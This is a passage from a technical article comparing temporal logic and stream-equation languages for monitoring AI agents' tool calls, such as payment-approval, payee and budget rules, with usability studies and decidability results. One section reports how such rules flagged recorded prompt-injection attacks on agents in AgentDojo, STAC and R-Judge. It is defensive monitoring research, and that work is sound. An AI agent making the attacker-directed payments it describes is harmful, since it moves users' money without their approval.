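| 54 | approve(B, 30) | empty | (B, 30) | no |
| 55 | pay(B, 30) | (B, 30) | empty | no |
| 69 | approve(C, 10) | empty | (C, 10) | no |
| 70 | pay(C, 10) | (C, 10) | empty | no |

The trigger has to read the previous value of `ready`, because the current value no longer contains the approval that the payment has just used. A published example by Bozzelli and Sánchez, as printed, mistakenly reads the current value. Its set `pending` contains the identifiers of unanswered requests. The check for unexpected grants reads this set after the equation has removed the granted identifier, so it would reject every grant that answers an earlier request.

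RTLola can express the same removal with `close`:

```
input approved: (UInt64, UInt32)
input paid: (UInt64, UInt32)
output ready(p, a)
  spawn with approved
  eval when p = approved.0 && a = approved.1 with true
  close when p = paid.0 && a = paid.1
trigger @paid !ready(paid.0, paid.1).hold(or: false)
```

Each input is a pair, and `.0` and `.1` select the payee and the amount. This specification works because a `close` condition takes effect only after the current step. At minute 2, the trigger can still read the instance for (A, 40) before the monitor deletes it. At minute 30, the instance no longer exists and the trigger fires.

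In MFOTL, the author can add variables to the LTL formula with "since":

```
always, for all p and a:
  pay(p, a) → previously ((not pay(p, a)) since approved(p, a))
```

It now requires a new approval between any two identical payments. MonPoly evaluates the part with "since" by adding a row to a table at each approval and removing it at the matching payment. On the example trace, that table has the same contents as Lola's `ready`, although the author wrote no instruction to remove anything.

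All three versions share a weakness of the LTL formula. If the user approves (A, 40) twice and the agent then makes both payments, the monitor wrongly reports the second. A set contains each pair only once, and RTLola does not create a second instance for the same pair. To fix this, the monitor has to count. In RTLola, with the same two inputs:

```
output approvals(p, a)
  spawn with approved
  eval when p = approved.0 && a = approved.1
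       with approvals(p, a).last(or: 0) + 1
output payments(p, a)
  spawn with paid
  eval when p = paid.0 && a = paid.1
       with payments(p, a).last(or: 0) + 1
trigger @paid payments(paid.0, paid.1).hold(or: 0)
              > approvals(paid.0, paid.1).hold(or: 0)
```

The trigger fires at minute 30, when (A, 40) has two payments and one approval. In Lola, a single stream can store the counts in a table. MFOTL needs its extension with counts:

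```
always, for all p, a, n, m:
  pay(p, a)
  and n = CNT of all i with once (pay(p, a) and tp(i))
  and m = CNT of all j with once (approved(p, a) and tp(j))
  → n <= m
```

This formula has the same gap as the grouped sums. If the user has never approved a payment, there is no m to compare with n, and the formula permits the payment. The simple formula with `once approved(p, a)` rejects such payments, so the policy needs both formulas. In RTLola, the default of 0 covers this case.

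Counting becomes unnecessary if each approval has its own identifier, k, and the payment includes it. Plain MFOTL can then express the rule:

```
always, for all p, a, k:
  pay(p, a, k) → once approved(p, a, k)
                 and not previously once (exists q, b: pay(q, b, k))
```

The agent may use an approval only for the payee and amount listed in the approval, and only if no earlier payment used the same approval identifier. In Lola, the set `ready` would also work correctly, since two approvals would no longer look the same. Kekatos and colleagues recommend recording twelve fields for every event, including an approval identifier.

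### Reading a stream that does not exist

With a separate stream for each payee, the monitor may try to read an instance that it never created or has already deleted. A set does not have this kind of error. In the older version of RTLola that Torfah describes, reading a missing instance creates it. The current version requires an explicit `spawn` and rejects any read that might fail unless the author supplies a default.

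Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Kohn (2026), in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams*, prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a specification is free of such errors. A read is safe if the stream being read has a value whenever the reading stream needs one. In effect, a checker must show that the condition for evaluating the reading stream implies the condition for evaluating the stream being read. These conditions can contain arithmetic on stream values, and no algorithm can decide all implications of that kind.

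Their solution is a type system that accepts only reads it can prove safe. A stream's type describes the times at which the stream has a value. It starts from the inputs or the clock that drive the stream, and a `when` condition then narrows it down. Such types are called refinement types. Suppose one stream records payments above 50, and another, for payments above 30, reads it directly:

```
output large
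  eval when amount > 50 with amount
output medium
  eval when amount > 30 with large
```

The read would fail for a payment of 40, so the type checker rejects the specification.

For parameterized streams, the checker must also confirm that the right instance exists. It accepts a direct read only if both streams take their parameter from the same `spawn` expression. A stream that computes each payee's average payment could therefore read that payee's total and count directly, if all three streams also have matching conditions for evaluation and closing. The checker would reject `known(payee)` without `hold` in the payee rule, because nothing guarantees that a lookup has returned the current payee. The rule needs a default because its purpose is to detect payees that no lookup has returned.

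The checker cannot decide every implication, so it sometimes rejects a safe specification. It compares conditions mainly by their text and does not infer, for example, that every number above 70 is also above 50. According to the RTLola tutorial by Baumeister and colleagues, it does handle the rule that "A and B" implies A. A specification writer can therefore use `amount > 50 && amount > 70` to get a safe read accepted.

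The guarantee covers failed reads and not the meaning of the rule. The payee specification with the wrong default, `true`, would pass every check.

The analysis runs once, before monitoring starts. On six aerospace specifications, it took between 0.69 milliseconds for a 9-line specification and 611 milliseconds for an 86-line one, on a laptop from 2020. Baumeister and colleagues also generated artificial specifications to represent the worst case. With 100 streams and 100 parts in the longest condition, the analysis finished within 18 seconds.

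### Rules that combine several collections

The payee rule compares each payment with one collection of stored values. Some rules need more than one. Suppose the agent may pay an account only if the account belongs to a vendor who has sent an invoice. In MFOTL, this takes one more variable:

```
always, for all p and a:
  pay(p, a) → exists v: (once invoice(v)) and (once account(v, p))
```

MonPoly stores one table of vendors that have sent invoices and another of vendors and their accounts. It combines rows from the two tables when they contain the same vendor, which is known as a join. If V and W have sent invoices, and the account table contains (V, A) and (X, B), the join produces only (V, A), so the agent may pay A but not B.

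In HLola, the author can store two sets and write a Haskell function that combines them. In RTLola, the author can create an instance for each pair of vendor and account:

```
input invoice: UInt64
input account: (UInt64, UInt64)
output invoiced(v)
  spawn with invoice
  eval when v = invoice with true
output match(v, p)
  spawn with account
  eval @payee with p = payee && invoiced(v).hold(or: false)
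trigger @payee !match.aggregate(over_instances: all, using: exists)
```

At every payment, each instance of `match` checks whether its account is the one being paid and whether its vendor has sent an invoice. The last line uses an instance aggregation to combine the latest values of all instances, and raises an alarm if none is true. The specification works, but the author has to decide which values become parameters, when to evaluate the instances and how to combine them. In the formula, the shared variable v makes these decisions unnecessary. The monitor also evaluates every stored pair at every payment, even though at most a few pairs concern the current payee.

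Finkbeiner, Hirschler and colleagues (2026), in *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries*, measured how such a search scales. Their monitor had to find the power-line pole nearest to a drone 190 times in one flight. In one version, parameterized streams stored all the poles. The other versions queried SQLite, a general-purpose database; Tile38, a database for geographic data; or a search tree the researchers wrote themselves.

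| Storage | 10,000 poles | 100,000 poles | 1.7 million poles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterized streams | 0.88 s | 24.4 s | infeasible |
| SQLite | 1.04 s | 11.6 s | 250 s |
| Tile38 | 0.0040 s | 0.0039 s | 0.0043 s |
| Their search tree | 0.0028 s | 0.0027 s | 0.0030 s |

Finding the nearest pole is harder than finding an exact account number, and few agents will deal with 100,000 payees, so the payee rule should not reach this limit. The experiment doesn't include MonPoly, so it doesn't show whether MonPoly's tables would scale better.

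### Asking an outside database

With the query extension, a monitor doesn't have to store the payees at all. It can ask the user's address book about each payment. In the notation of Finkbeiner and colleagues, the query could look like this:

```
input found: (QueryId, UInt64)
output asked: QueryId @payee :=
  query("SELECT count(*) FROM payees WHERE id = ?1",
        with: payee, into: found)
```

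Each payment triggers a query, with the account number in place of `?1`. The monitor keeps running while it waits for the answer, which arrives on the input stream `found`. Answers can arrive out of order, so each one carries the identifier of its query. A parameterized stream with one instance per identifier can then match each answer to its payment. Before monitoring starts, RTLola checks that the database returns the data type the input stream expects. If the database can't provide this information in advance, the author has to use an unchecked version and write the error handling into the specification.

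A query can also fail. A separate input stream reports whether each query has finished or failed, and the rule's author decides what a failure means. For the payee rule, a failed query should count as "unknown payee", since otherwise any payment would pass while the address book was offline. Finkbeiner and colleagues tested this mechanism with a weather service while they varied the drone's internet connection and briefly cut it off. The monitor warned about answers that took longer than half a second, reported the failed queries, and kept running. Because queries take time, the verdict on an agent's payment may come after the payment is made, unless something holds the tool call until the answer arrives.

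### The rules on recorded agent runs

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well such rules separate attacks from normal work. They used recorded runs from the public collections AgentDojo; STAC, which contains attacks made of individually harmless tool calls; and R-Judge, which contains agent records labelled safe or unsafe. A script translated the tool calls into events, and MonPoly checked the STAC attacks and a set of timed rules. No agent ran during the experiment, so the results show which recorded runs a rule would flag, but not how an agent would react to a blocked call.

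They first wrote five generic rules, each requiring approval before a risky type of action, such as deleting data or moving money.

| Collection | Attacks or unsafe runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, with the model GPT-4o | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 attacks | none in the collection |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 unsafe records | 16.3% of 270 |

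For STAC, three other monitors, including DejaVu and a formally verified one, flagged the same number of attacks as MonPoly, so a software error is unlikely. But the rules' temporal conditions had little effect on the verdicts. The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so a rule that requires approval for a type of action flags every action of that type. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

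The payee rule uses more of the trace. It flags a transfer only if the recipient has not appeared earlier in the account data as a sender or recipient. The rule was applied to AgentDojo's banking tasks, and a similar rule for email recipients was applied to its office tasks.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
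| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office: any sending or sharing without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

In banking, the more specific rule nearly halves the false alarms but lowers detection by about nine percentage points. The size of the improvement is uncertain because GPT-4o had only 25 harmless banking runs, so the drop from 44 to 24 percent is a drop from 11 runs to 6. Across 22 models, the median reduction was 8 percentage points. Kekatos and colleagues report that the rule removed false alarms in 75 of the 700 harmless banking runs from all models, or about 11 percent. It added none, but it could not have, because every transfer it flags would also break the generic rule.

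Some false alarms are unavoidable, because a legitimate first payment to a new payee also breaks the rule. In any language, such a rule works only if the monitor's history comes from sources an attacker can't write to.

Approvals are missing from these recordings mainly because of how the runs work. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start of each run, and so never has a chance to approve anything. In STAC, the user can reply, but only 3 of the 483 runs contain words of permission before the harmful step. Approvals do occur in other collections, such as the customer-service conversations in τ-bench, where 52.5 percent of 1,980 runs include the user's permission before the agent changes any data. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't show whether an approval rule would stop one. The three main collections also lack time stamps, so Kekatos and colleagues tested rules with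 time limits only on logs they had written themselves.

One reason they give for choosing MonPoly is that they consider RTLola and TeSSLa strong at numeric calculations but weaker at joins over unlimited sets of values, such as arbitrary payee names. They did not run either tool in this study, although they have combined MonPoly with RTLola in other work. Their judgement is plausible for the vendor rule, where the formula needs one extra variable and RTLola needs two parameterized streams and an aggregation. It is less convincing for the payee rule that they tested, which only requires finding one value in one collection. A set or a parameterized stream can do that in a few lines.

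## Which style is easier to read and to write correctly?

Experiments show that people often misread temporal logic and write formulas that don't mean what they intended. None of these experiments tested Lola, RTLola or TeSSLa, so the case for stream equations rests on how they work and on results for other languages.

### Three meanings of "declarative"

Supporters of both styles call their specifications declarative. The word can mean that the order of statements doesn't matter, that the author writes no update steps, or that the author specifies a condition but not how to compute it.

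The order of stream equations doesn't matter. An author can put the budget trigger above the equation for `total`, and the monitor computes the same values.

Equations also contain no update steps. In Python, `total = total + amount` overwrites a stored number, so the result depends on when the line runs and how often. In Lola, `total := total[-1, 0] + amount` relates the values at two neighbouring positions, and the monitor determines what to store and when to discard it. Ceresa and colleagues call Lola declarative because its equations relate input streams to output streams. The difference from Python is easy to miss in the written code, and the RTLola tutorial by Baumeister and colleagues even compares equations to variable assignments, except that the monitor applies them again at every position.

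Only some equations state a condition without giving a method for checking it. The formula `once approve` states only that an approval has occurred. The equation `approved := approve or approved[-1, false]` gives a method, which is to combine the current event with the previous answer. A reader has to follow it over several events to see that it means the same thing as the formula. RTLola's sliding windows are closer to a formula, since the author asks for a count over 60 minutes and the monitor manages the buckets. The recursive MFOTL definition of a running total, though, is as much a method as the Lola equation.

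### One ordering rule in both styles

Here is the rule "no payment before an approval" in past-time LTL and in Lola:

```
LTL:   always (pay → once approve)

Lola:  approved := approve or approved[-1, false]
       trigger pay and not approved
```

Both versions find the same violations on every trace. A reviewer of the formula has to know the operators and check whether the formula matches the user's intent. The formula allows any number of payments after a single approval, and it is unclear from the English sentence whether the user wants that.

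A reviewer of the equations has the same question about intent, and must also check that the helper stream `approved` means what its name suggests, because the trigger line can look correct even when the stream is defined wrongly. With the default `true`, the stream would be true from the start and the trigger would never fire. Without the offset, as `approved := approve`, it would be true only at the approval itself, so every payment would raise an alarm.

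The RTLola tutorial contains a small example of this problem. Its drone monitor raises the alarm "Too close to the intruder" when the distance to an obstacle is below 0.1 and a helper stream called `closer` is true:

```
output closer: Bool :=
  distance.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: distance) >= distance
```

`closer` uses `>=`, so it is also true when the distance hasn't changed. It is always true at the first reading, because the monitor compares that reading with itself. A drone hovering next to a tree would keep setting off the alarm without getting any closer. That may be sensible in a collision warning, but a reader wouldn't expect it from the name.

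LTL's operators can also cause mistakes. An author could also write the ordering rule as `(not pay) until approve`, but the standard "until" requires its second part to become true eventually, so this formula also requires an approval. An agent that looks up a payee and then stops would violate it. *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) presents a formula of this form as a correct translation of "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened", even though the paper's own definition of "until" includes the extra requirement. The requirement is explicit in the stream equation for "until", because its default of `false` applies when the trace ends before the second part becomes true.

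In both styles, one can also mistakenly write a rule whose condition never occurs. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) gives the standard example: "every request is eventually granted" holds on any trace without requests. If a payment tool is named `transfer` but the monitor checks for `pay`, neither the formula nor the equations will ever report anything.

### Showing why a rule failed

Named streams help the user see why an alarm was raised. At minute 55 of the example trace, a monitor can show that `total` is 110. A second rule, such as a warning at 80 percent, can use the same stream. The parts of a deeply nested formula have no names, so if the monitor reports only "false", the user has to find out which part failed.

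Better tools can remove much of this difference. Every part of a past-time formula has a truth value at every event, and a monitor that evaluates the formula part by part already computes those values. *Computer Says No* (2025), a post by a developer of the testing tool Quickstrom, describes a checker that turns failed LTL formulas into plain-language error messages. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) shows that explaining formulas is still an active research topic.

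Rule writers can also inspect formulas before using them. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool for signal temporal logic. A user writes a formula, inspects its meaning using examples and plots, and revises it if it differs from the intended rule. The research team have backgrounds in logic and still found the tool useful for their own formulas.

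### How often people get temporal logic wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how people read and write LTL after two of them attended a research talk where nobody in the audience noticed a mistake in the introduction to LTL. They first collected questions and typical errors from 90 students. Three other groups then translated short formulas into English and English sentences into LTL. Most of the translation questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

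| Group | Wrong answers, LTL to English | Wrong answers, English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing was harder than reading in every group. The researchers' figure for writing is less certain than the students' because each researcher translated only two sentences. Participants also had no tool to test their formulas.

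The most common writing error was leaving out "always". Without it, the ordering rule becomes `pay → once approve`, which applies only to the first event. In the example trace that event is a lookup, so the formula is true even if the agent later pays without approval. Lola prevents this mistake for a rule's outermost "always", because a trigger applies at every position. Monitors that evaluate a formula at every event, such as MonPoly, also prevent it.

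About half of the 57 students also believed that `x until y` can hold even if y never occurs. Others applied a condition at the wrong step, such as the current one instead of the next. Greenman and colleagues suggest that languages could represent positions explicitly, perhaps with labels. Lola's offsets do this with numbers, though the study didn't test whether numbers help. The study also used only future operators, so its error rates may not apply to "once" and "since".

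Agent runs end, so the finite-trace version of LTL is more relevant to them. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) reports a survey on this version with three groups who already knew LTL. It again found mistakes, even among experts. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes an LTL tutor based on these misconceptions.

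Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested a task closer to reviewing a rule. They showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with rules for one team in signal temporal logic. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey them. On average, they judged 45 percent of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

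Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent. Participants tended to answer "valid", and they were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods were about equally confident in their wrong and right answers.

Each rule set appeared as a formula, as indented English or as a decision tree, and the format made no significant difference to accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the whole problem. Participants had to imagine everything a set of rules permits, and a reviewer of stream equations has to do the same. Readable names may help less with this than supporters of equations expect.

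In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), accuracy was 65 percent. Active learning exercises, with or without feedback, made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

### Event queries and ready-made patterns

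In their experiment, Czepa and colleagues compared LTL with EPL, a query language for event streams, and with a set of ready-made patterns that have names such as "a precedes b" and "a occurs at most n times". An EPL specification consists of an initial truth value and a list of queries, each of which changes that value when a certain sequence of events occurs. This resembles a Boolean stream that keeps its value until an event changes it, but EPL queries are not stream equations.

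The 215 participants were computer science students, and each used only one language. They had a week to study it and then formalized five rules about loans, surgery and the renovation of buildings with lead paint. Three experts graded how well each answer captured the meaning of the rule.

| Language | Bachelor's students | Master's students | Students with at least a year of industry experience |
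|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| EPL | 38% | 50% | 44% |
| Patterns | 50% | 47% | 49% |

Master's students and those with industry experience scored significantly higher with EPL and with patterns than with LTL, and the difference between EPL and patterns was not statistically significant. Bachelor's students' LTL answers scored 57 percent for syntax but only 28 percent for meaning, so a tool that checks only syntax would miss many of the errors.

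Czepa and Zdun (2020), in *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, found the same order for reading. Across two experiments with 216 participants, patterns were easiest to understand, followed by EPL and then LTL. The EPL results give some indirect support to the stream style, because they suggest explicit state changes are easier to handle than LTL operators. But patterns did at least as well, and they hide both the operators and the state.

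Patterns also cover a large share of ordinary rules. *Events in Property Patterns* cites a collection of more than 500 temporal properties, over 90 percent of which fit one of a small set of patterns. The ordering rule above, written as a pattern, is "Approve precedes pay." Patterns can limit how often something happens but cannot add up amounts, so a budget still needs an equation or a sum.

A language can offer both patterns and equations. Ceresa and colleagues implement LTL and MTL as small libraries on top of Lola equations, and a library could offer "a precedes b" in the same way. Rule authors would then write the pattern, and only the library's developers would have to write the equation correctly.

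### Rules translated by language models

A language model could spare users from writing either style. *ReasonSTL* (2026) trains a model to translate plain language into signal temporal logic, using tools and rewards for intermediate steps. Its test set, STL-Bench, includes operators that refer to the past and to the moment when a value crosses a threshold.

The threshold operators matter because plain language is often ambiguous. Greenman and colleagues used "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light is on now or later, but some students reasonably took it to mean that the light is off now and will switch on. Agent rules can be ambiguous too, since "at most two payments an hour" can refer to any 60 minutes or to each clock hour. If a clock hour starts at minute 0 of the example trace, the payment at minute 55 breaks the rule on both readings, while the payment at minute 70 breaks it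 only on the first. Even a better translator can't determine which reading the user meant without checking with the user.

Someone also has to approve the translation, and the participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment were too willing to accept faulty rules. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications to choose from, along with examples of the behaviour each one allows. This suits language models, which can easily produce several candidates. For the ordering rule, three very short traces are enough to expose all the faulty versions discussed above:

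| Version | approve, pay | lookup, pay | lookup only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended result | allowed | violation | allowed |
| `always (pay → once approve)` | allowed | violation | allowed |
| The same formula without "always" | allowed | allowed (wrong) | allowed |
| `(not pay) until approve` | allowed | violation | violation (wrong) |
| Lola equations with default `false` | allowed | violation | allowed |
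| Lola equations with default `true` | allowed | allowed (wrong) | allowed |
| Lola equations without the offset | violation (wrong) | violation | allowed |

Each faulty version gives one wrong result, and no single trace exposes all of them. A user can judge the three traces without knowing either language.

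## What can be proved about a set of rules before it runs?

If rules use only true-or-false values, a program can check them completely before the agent starts, whether the author wrote them in LTL or as stream equations. No program can do this for every set of stream equations that uses unbounded numbers, or for every MFOTL rule that allows unlimited payee names. An author can still prove individual statements about such rules, for example that an enforced budget never exceeds 100.

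### Five questions about a rule set

| Question | What a checker looks for |
|---|---|
| Can the agent do its job within the rules? | A trace with a payment and no alarm |
| Do two rules conflict? | A trace with a payment that satisfies both |
| Is a rule redundant? | A trace that breaks this rule and no other |
| Did an edit change the meaning? | A trace on which the old and new versions disagree |
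| How much memory does the monitor need? | The largest number of values it ever stores |

The first two searches look for a trace that contains a payment, because an agent that does nothing satisfies most rules. Suppose one rule forbids payments before the first approval, and another forbids approvals before the first payment. Either rule alone allows both events, but together they prevent both from ever happening. A checker that accepted any trace satisfying the rules would report no conflict, because a trace with neither event satisfies both.

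The first four questions are all about whether a certain kind of trace exists. If the checker finds one, the author can read it as an example, like the three short traces that exposed faulty versions of the ordering rule. For the redundancy question, the author hopes the checker finds such a trace, since otherwise the rule adds nothing.

### Comparing two Boolean rules

Take the two approval rules from earlier. The simple one requires some approval before a payment, and the stricter one requires a new approval between any two payments:

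```
approved := approve or approved[-1, false]
open     := approve or (not pay and open[-1, false])
```

The simple rule raises an alarm at a payment if `approved` is false, and the stricter one if `open` was false at the previous event. A checker can start with both streams false and try every possible event:

| `approved` and `open` before | After an approval | After a payment | Alarm at that payment |
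|---|---|---|---|
| false, false | true, true | false, false | Both rules |
| true, true | true, true | true, false | Neither rule |
| true, false | true, true | true, false | Only the stricter rule |

Other events change nothing, so the search ends after three combinations. It answers two of the questions. The rules differ on the trace "approve, pay, pay", and the simple rule is redundant beside the stricter one, which raises an alarm whenever the simple rule does.

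A specification that stores k Booleans can reach up to 2^k combinations, so a full table soon becomes too large. The checker can avoid the table by guessing one event at a time and storing only the current combination and a counter that stops the search after 2^k steps. By Savitch's theorem, a search without guessing needs at most the square of that memory. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. The running time can still double with every added Boolean.

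LTL has the same complexity, because its formulas translate into Boolean equations of proportional size. A much more efficient method is unlikely to exist. The proof by Bozzelli and Sánchez uses a puzzle about covering a floor with square tiles so that the colours of touching edges match. The floor has a fixed number of columns and any number of rows. Deciding whether a valid floor exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

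A trace can list the tiles of a tiling problem row by row. A rule only has to compare each tile with the next one and with the one below it, which comes a fixed number of positions later. Stream equations make these comparisons with offsets, and LTL makes them with nested "next" operators. Deciding whether any trace satisfies the rules is therefore PSPACE-complete for both.

### The extra cost of circular equations

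Bozzelli and Sánchez report that some questions are harder to decide for Boolean Lola in general. Deciding whether two specifications are equivalent, for example, is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the specification.

The proof uses a floor whose rows are exponentially long. An offset that reaches the next row would be too long to write out, so the specification guesses. It contains equations of this form:

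```
mark := if E then mark else not mark
```

Where E is true, both values of `mark` satisfy the equation, so the trace doesn't determine the stream. Such streams can mark any two tiles, and further equations require the two tiles to clash and to be in the same column of neighbouring rows. The specification therefore has a solution exactly when the floor is faulty. To decide whether every trace has a solution, a checker has to track all possible guesses at once, and there are exponentially many.

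A well-formed specification can't guess, because the equation for `mark` refers to itself with offset 0. Every trace has exactly one solution. To compare two well-formed specifications, a checker can put them side by side and add one stream:

```
differ := (alarm1 and not alarm2) or (alarm2 and not alarm1)
```

The specifications raise the same alarms if `differ` can never be true. Checking this is again a search for one trace, here one that makes `differ` true, so it needs only polynomial memory. If the equations have no forward references, the search is the same as in the approval example. With forward references, the checker also guesses future values and confirms them as the trace continues.

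| Question | Boolean Lola in general | Well-formed Boolean Lola |
|---|---|---|
| Does any trace have a solution? | PSPACE-complete | Always yes |
| Does every trace have a solution? | EXPSPACE-complete | Always yes |
| Does some trace have several solutions? | PSPACE-complete | Always no |
| Does every trace have exactly one solution? | At least PSPACE-hard, at most exponential time | Always yes |
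| Do two specifications give the same outputs? | EXPSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Requiring Boolean specifications to be well-formed does not reduce what they can express. Bozzelli and Sánchez show how to rewrite any Boolean specification that always has exactly one solution into a well-formed one, although the rewriting can take doubly exponential time. For monitors, checking stream equations is no harder than checking LTL formulas.

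### Is equivalence in TeSSLa easier?

Convent and colleagues state a theorem that equivalence of specifications in TeSSLa's Boolean fragment is in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. If that time were polynomial in the length of the specification, TeSSLa would be much easier to check than LTL.

The proof turns each specification into a deterministic automaton. Comparing two such automata takes time polynomial in their size. A later thesis by Scheffel, a co-author of the TeSSLa paper, uses the same construction and also counts the time needed to build the automata. Each `last` operator needs separate states for a stored "true" and a stored "false", and combining the operators multiplies their states, so twenty operators can require more than a million states. The thesis therefore gives exponential time as the upper limit.

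The original claim of a polynomial-time test can't hold when time is measured against the length of the specification, unless P = PSPACE. Past-time LTL translates into this fragment without growing much, so such a test would also decide LTL satisfiability in polynomial time. The event-by-event search also works for TeSSLa, so the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for well-formed Lola.

Scheffel also examines what happens when Boolean TeSSLa gains other features. The results are upper limits, so the true cost may be lower.

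| Added to Boolean TeSSLa | Equivalence of two specifications |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Exponential time |
| Future references | Exponential memory |
| Comparing elapsed time with constants | Exponential memory |
| Both of these | Undecidable |
| One stack of Booleans | Decidable |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every specification. The fourth row matters for the receipt rule because that rule needs elapsed time. A backward-looking version, which checks whether an old payment still has no receipt, is in the decidable part. Future references let a specification make a nondeterministic choice and check it later, which makes it equivalent to a nondeterministic timed automaton. Whether two such automata are equivalent is undecidable, even though all the values are Boolean.

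Checking remains possible with one stack, even though a stack has no built-in size limit. An algorithm can determine in exponential time whether the stack has a maximum height and, if so, what it is. A second stack would make the language Turing-complete.

### How two counters end automatic checking

Two counters are enough to reach the same limit. A two-counter machine is a program with two whole numbers, a and b, that start at 0. Each line adds 1 to a number, or tests whether a number is 0 and subtracts 1 if it isn't, and then names the next line. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that such machines can imitate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide whether a given machine ever stops. This one sets a to 2 and then moves its value to b:

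```
1: add 1 to a, go to 2
2: add 1 to a, go to 3
3: if a is 0, go to 5; otherwise subtract 1 from a, go to 4
4: add 1 to b, go to 3
5: stop
```

Three Lola equations run this program, one step per event:

```
line := if line[-1, 0] = 3 and a[-1, 0] = 0 then 5
        else if line[-1, 0] = 4 then 3
        else if line[-1, 0] = 5 then 5
        else line[-1, 0] + 1
a    := a[-1, 0] + (if line[-1, 0] = 1 or line[-1, 0] = 2 then 1 else 0)
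                 - (if line[-1, 0] = 3 and a[-1, 0] > 0 then 1 else 0)
b    := b[-1, 0] + (if line[-1, 0] = 4 then 1 else 0)
trigger line = 5
```

The streams show the line that comes next and the values of the counters before it.

| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `line` | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| `a` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `b` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

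The trigger fires at the eighth event, whatever the events are. Any other two-counter program can be translated in the same way, and its trigger can fire only if the program stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether a trigger can fire could therefore also tell whether any given two-counter program stops, which no algorithm can do. The questions about redundancy and edits are also undecidable, because checking whether the trigger can fire amounts to checking whether the specification is equivalent to one that never raises an alarm.

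The specification still passes the checks that depend only on the form of its equations. It is well-formed because every equation refers only to previous values, and the monitor stores three numbers. Lola can therefore guarantee that the monitor will always compute an answer, but nobody can predict in general what it will be.

### MFOTL reaches the same limit with names

It would be unfair to compare equations over integers with formulas over Booleans. MFOTL also has unlimited data, and its satisfiability is undecidable even without sums or time limits. Approval identifiers are enough to show this. Suppose each event can open or close one identifier, k:

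```
always, for all k:  open(k) → not previously once open(k)
always, for all k:  close(k) → (previously once open(k))
                               and not previously once close(k)
always, for all k:  (zero and once open(k)) → once close(k)
```

The number of open identifiers acts as a counter. Opening a new identifier adds 1, closing one subtracts 1, and the third formula allows the event `zero` only when none is open. A second set of identifiers provides the second counter, and ordinary LTL formulas can specify the order in which the program's lines run. A trace can obey all these rules and reach "stop" only if the program stops.

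Both styles allow complete checks with Boolean data and lose them with unlimited data, so the loss comes from the data and not from writing equations. The styles differ in how easily an author loses complete checks. In a stream language, two integer streams are enough. In MFOTL, it happens when the author uses identifiers or payees, which are also the reason for choosing MFOTL over LTL.

Many agent rules don't need unlimited data. A budget of 100 in whole units, without refunds, needs only 102 states, so the monitor can stop counting at 101:

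```
total := min(101, total[-1, 0] + amount)
```

If a checker treats every total above 101 as 101, it can check the budget rule as completely as a Boolean rule. This capping gives wrong results if refunds can lower the total, because a refund of 20 would reduce a real total of 110 to 90 but the capped total of 101 to 81.

The rate rule is also finite if time stamps are whole minutes, because all payments at least 60 minutes old are equivalent. The payee rule is finite if the list of payees is fixed. The approval rule also needs limits on amounts and on the number of unused approvals.

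Because RTLola's numbers have a fixed size, an event-driven specification without parameterized streams also has finitely many states. This alone helps little in practice, because two 32-bit totals have about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations. A checker has to reason about the numbers instead of trying every combination.

### Proving that an enforced budget holds

An author usually has one particular specification, and a proof for that one may be short. The budget specifications so far only observe payments. This version decides whether each proposed payment may go ahead:

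```
allowed := total[-1, 0] + amount <= 100
total   := total[-1, 0] + (if allowed then amount else 0)
```

The input `amount` is the proposed payment, or 0 at other events. On the example trace, with only this rule in force, the monitor allows both payments of 40, blocks the 30 and allows the 10, so the total ends at 90.

The claim is that `total` never exceeds 100 on any trace. The proof is by induction on the number of events.

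- **First event.** The previous total is the default, 0. If the monitor allows the payment, the new total is `0 + amount`, which the condition in `allowed` limits to 100. If not, the new total is 0.
- **Every later event.** Assume that the previous total is at most 100. If the monitor allows the payment, the condition again limits the new total to 100. If not, the total stays the same and is still at most 100.

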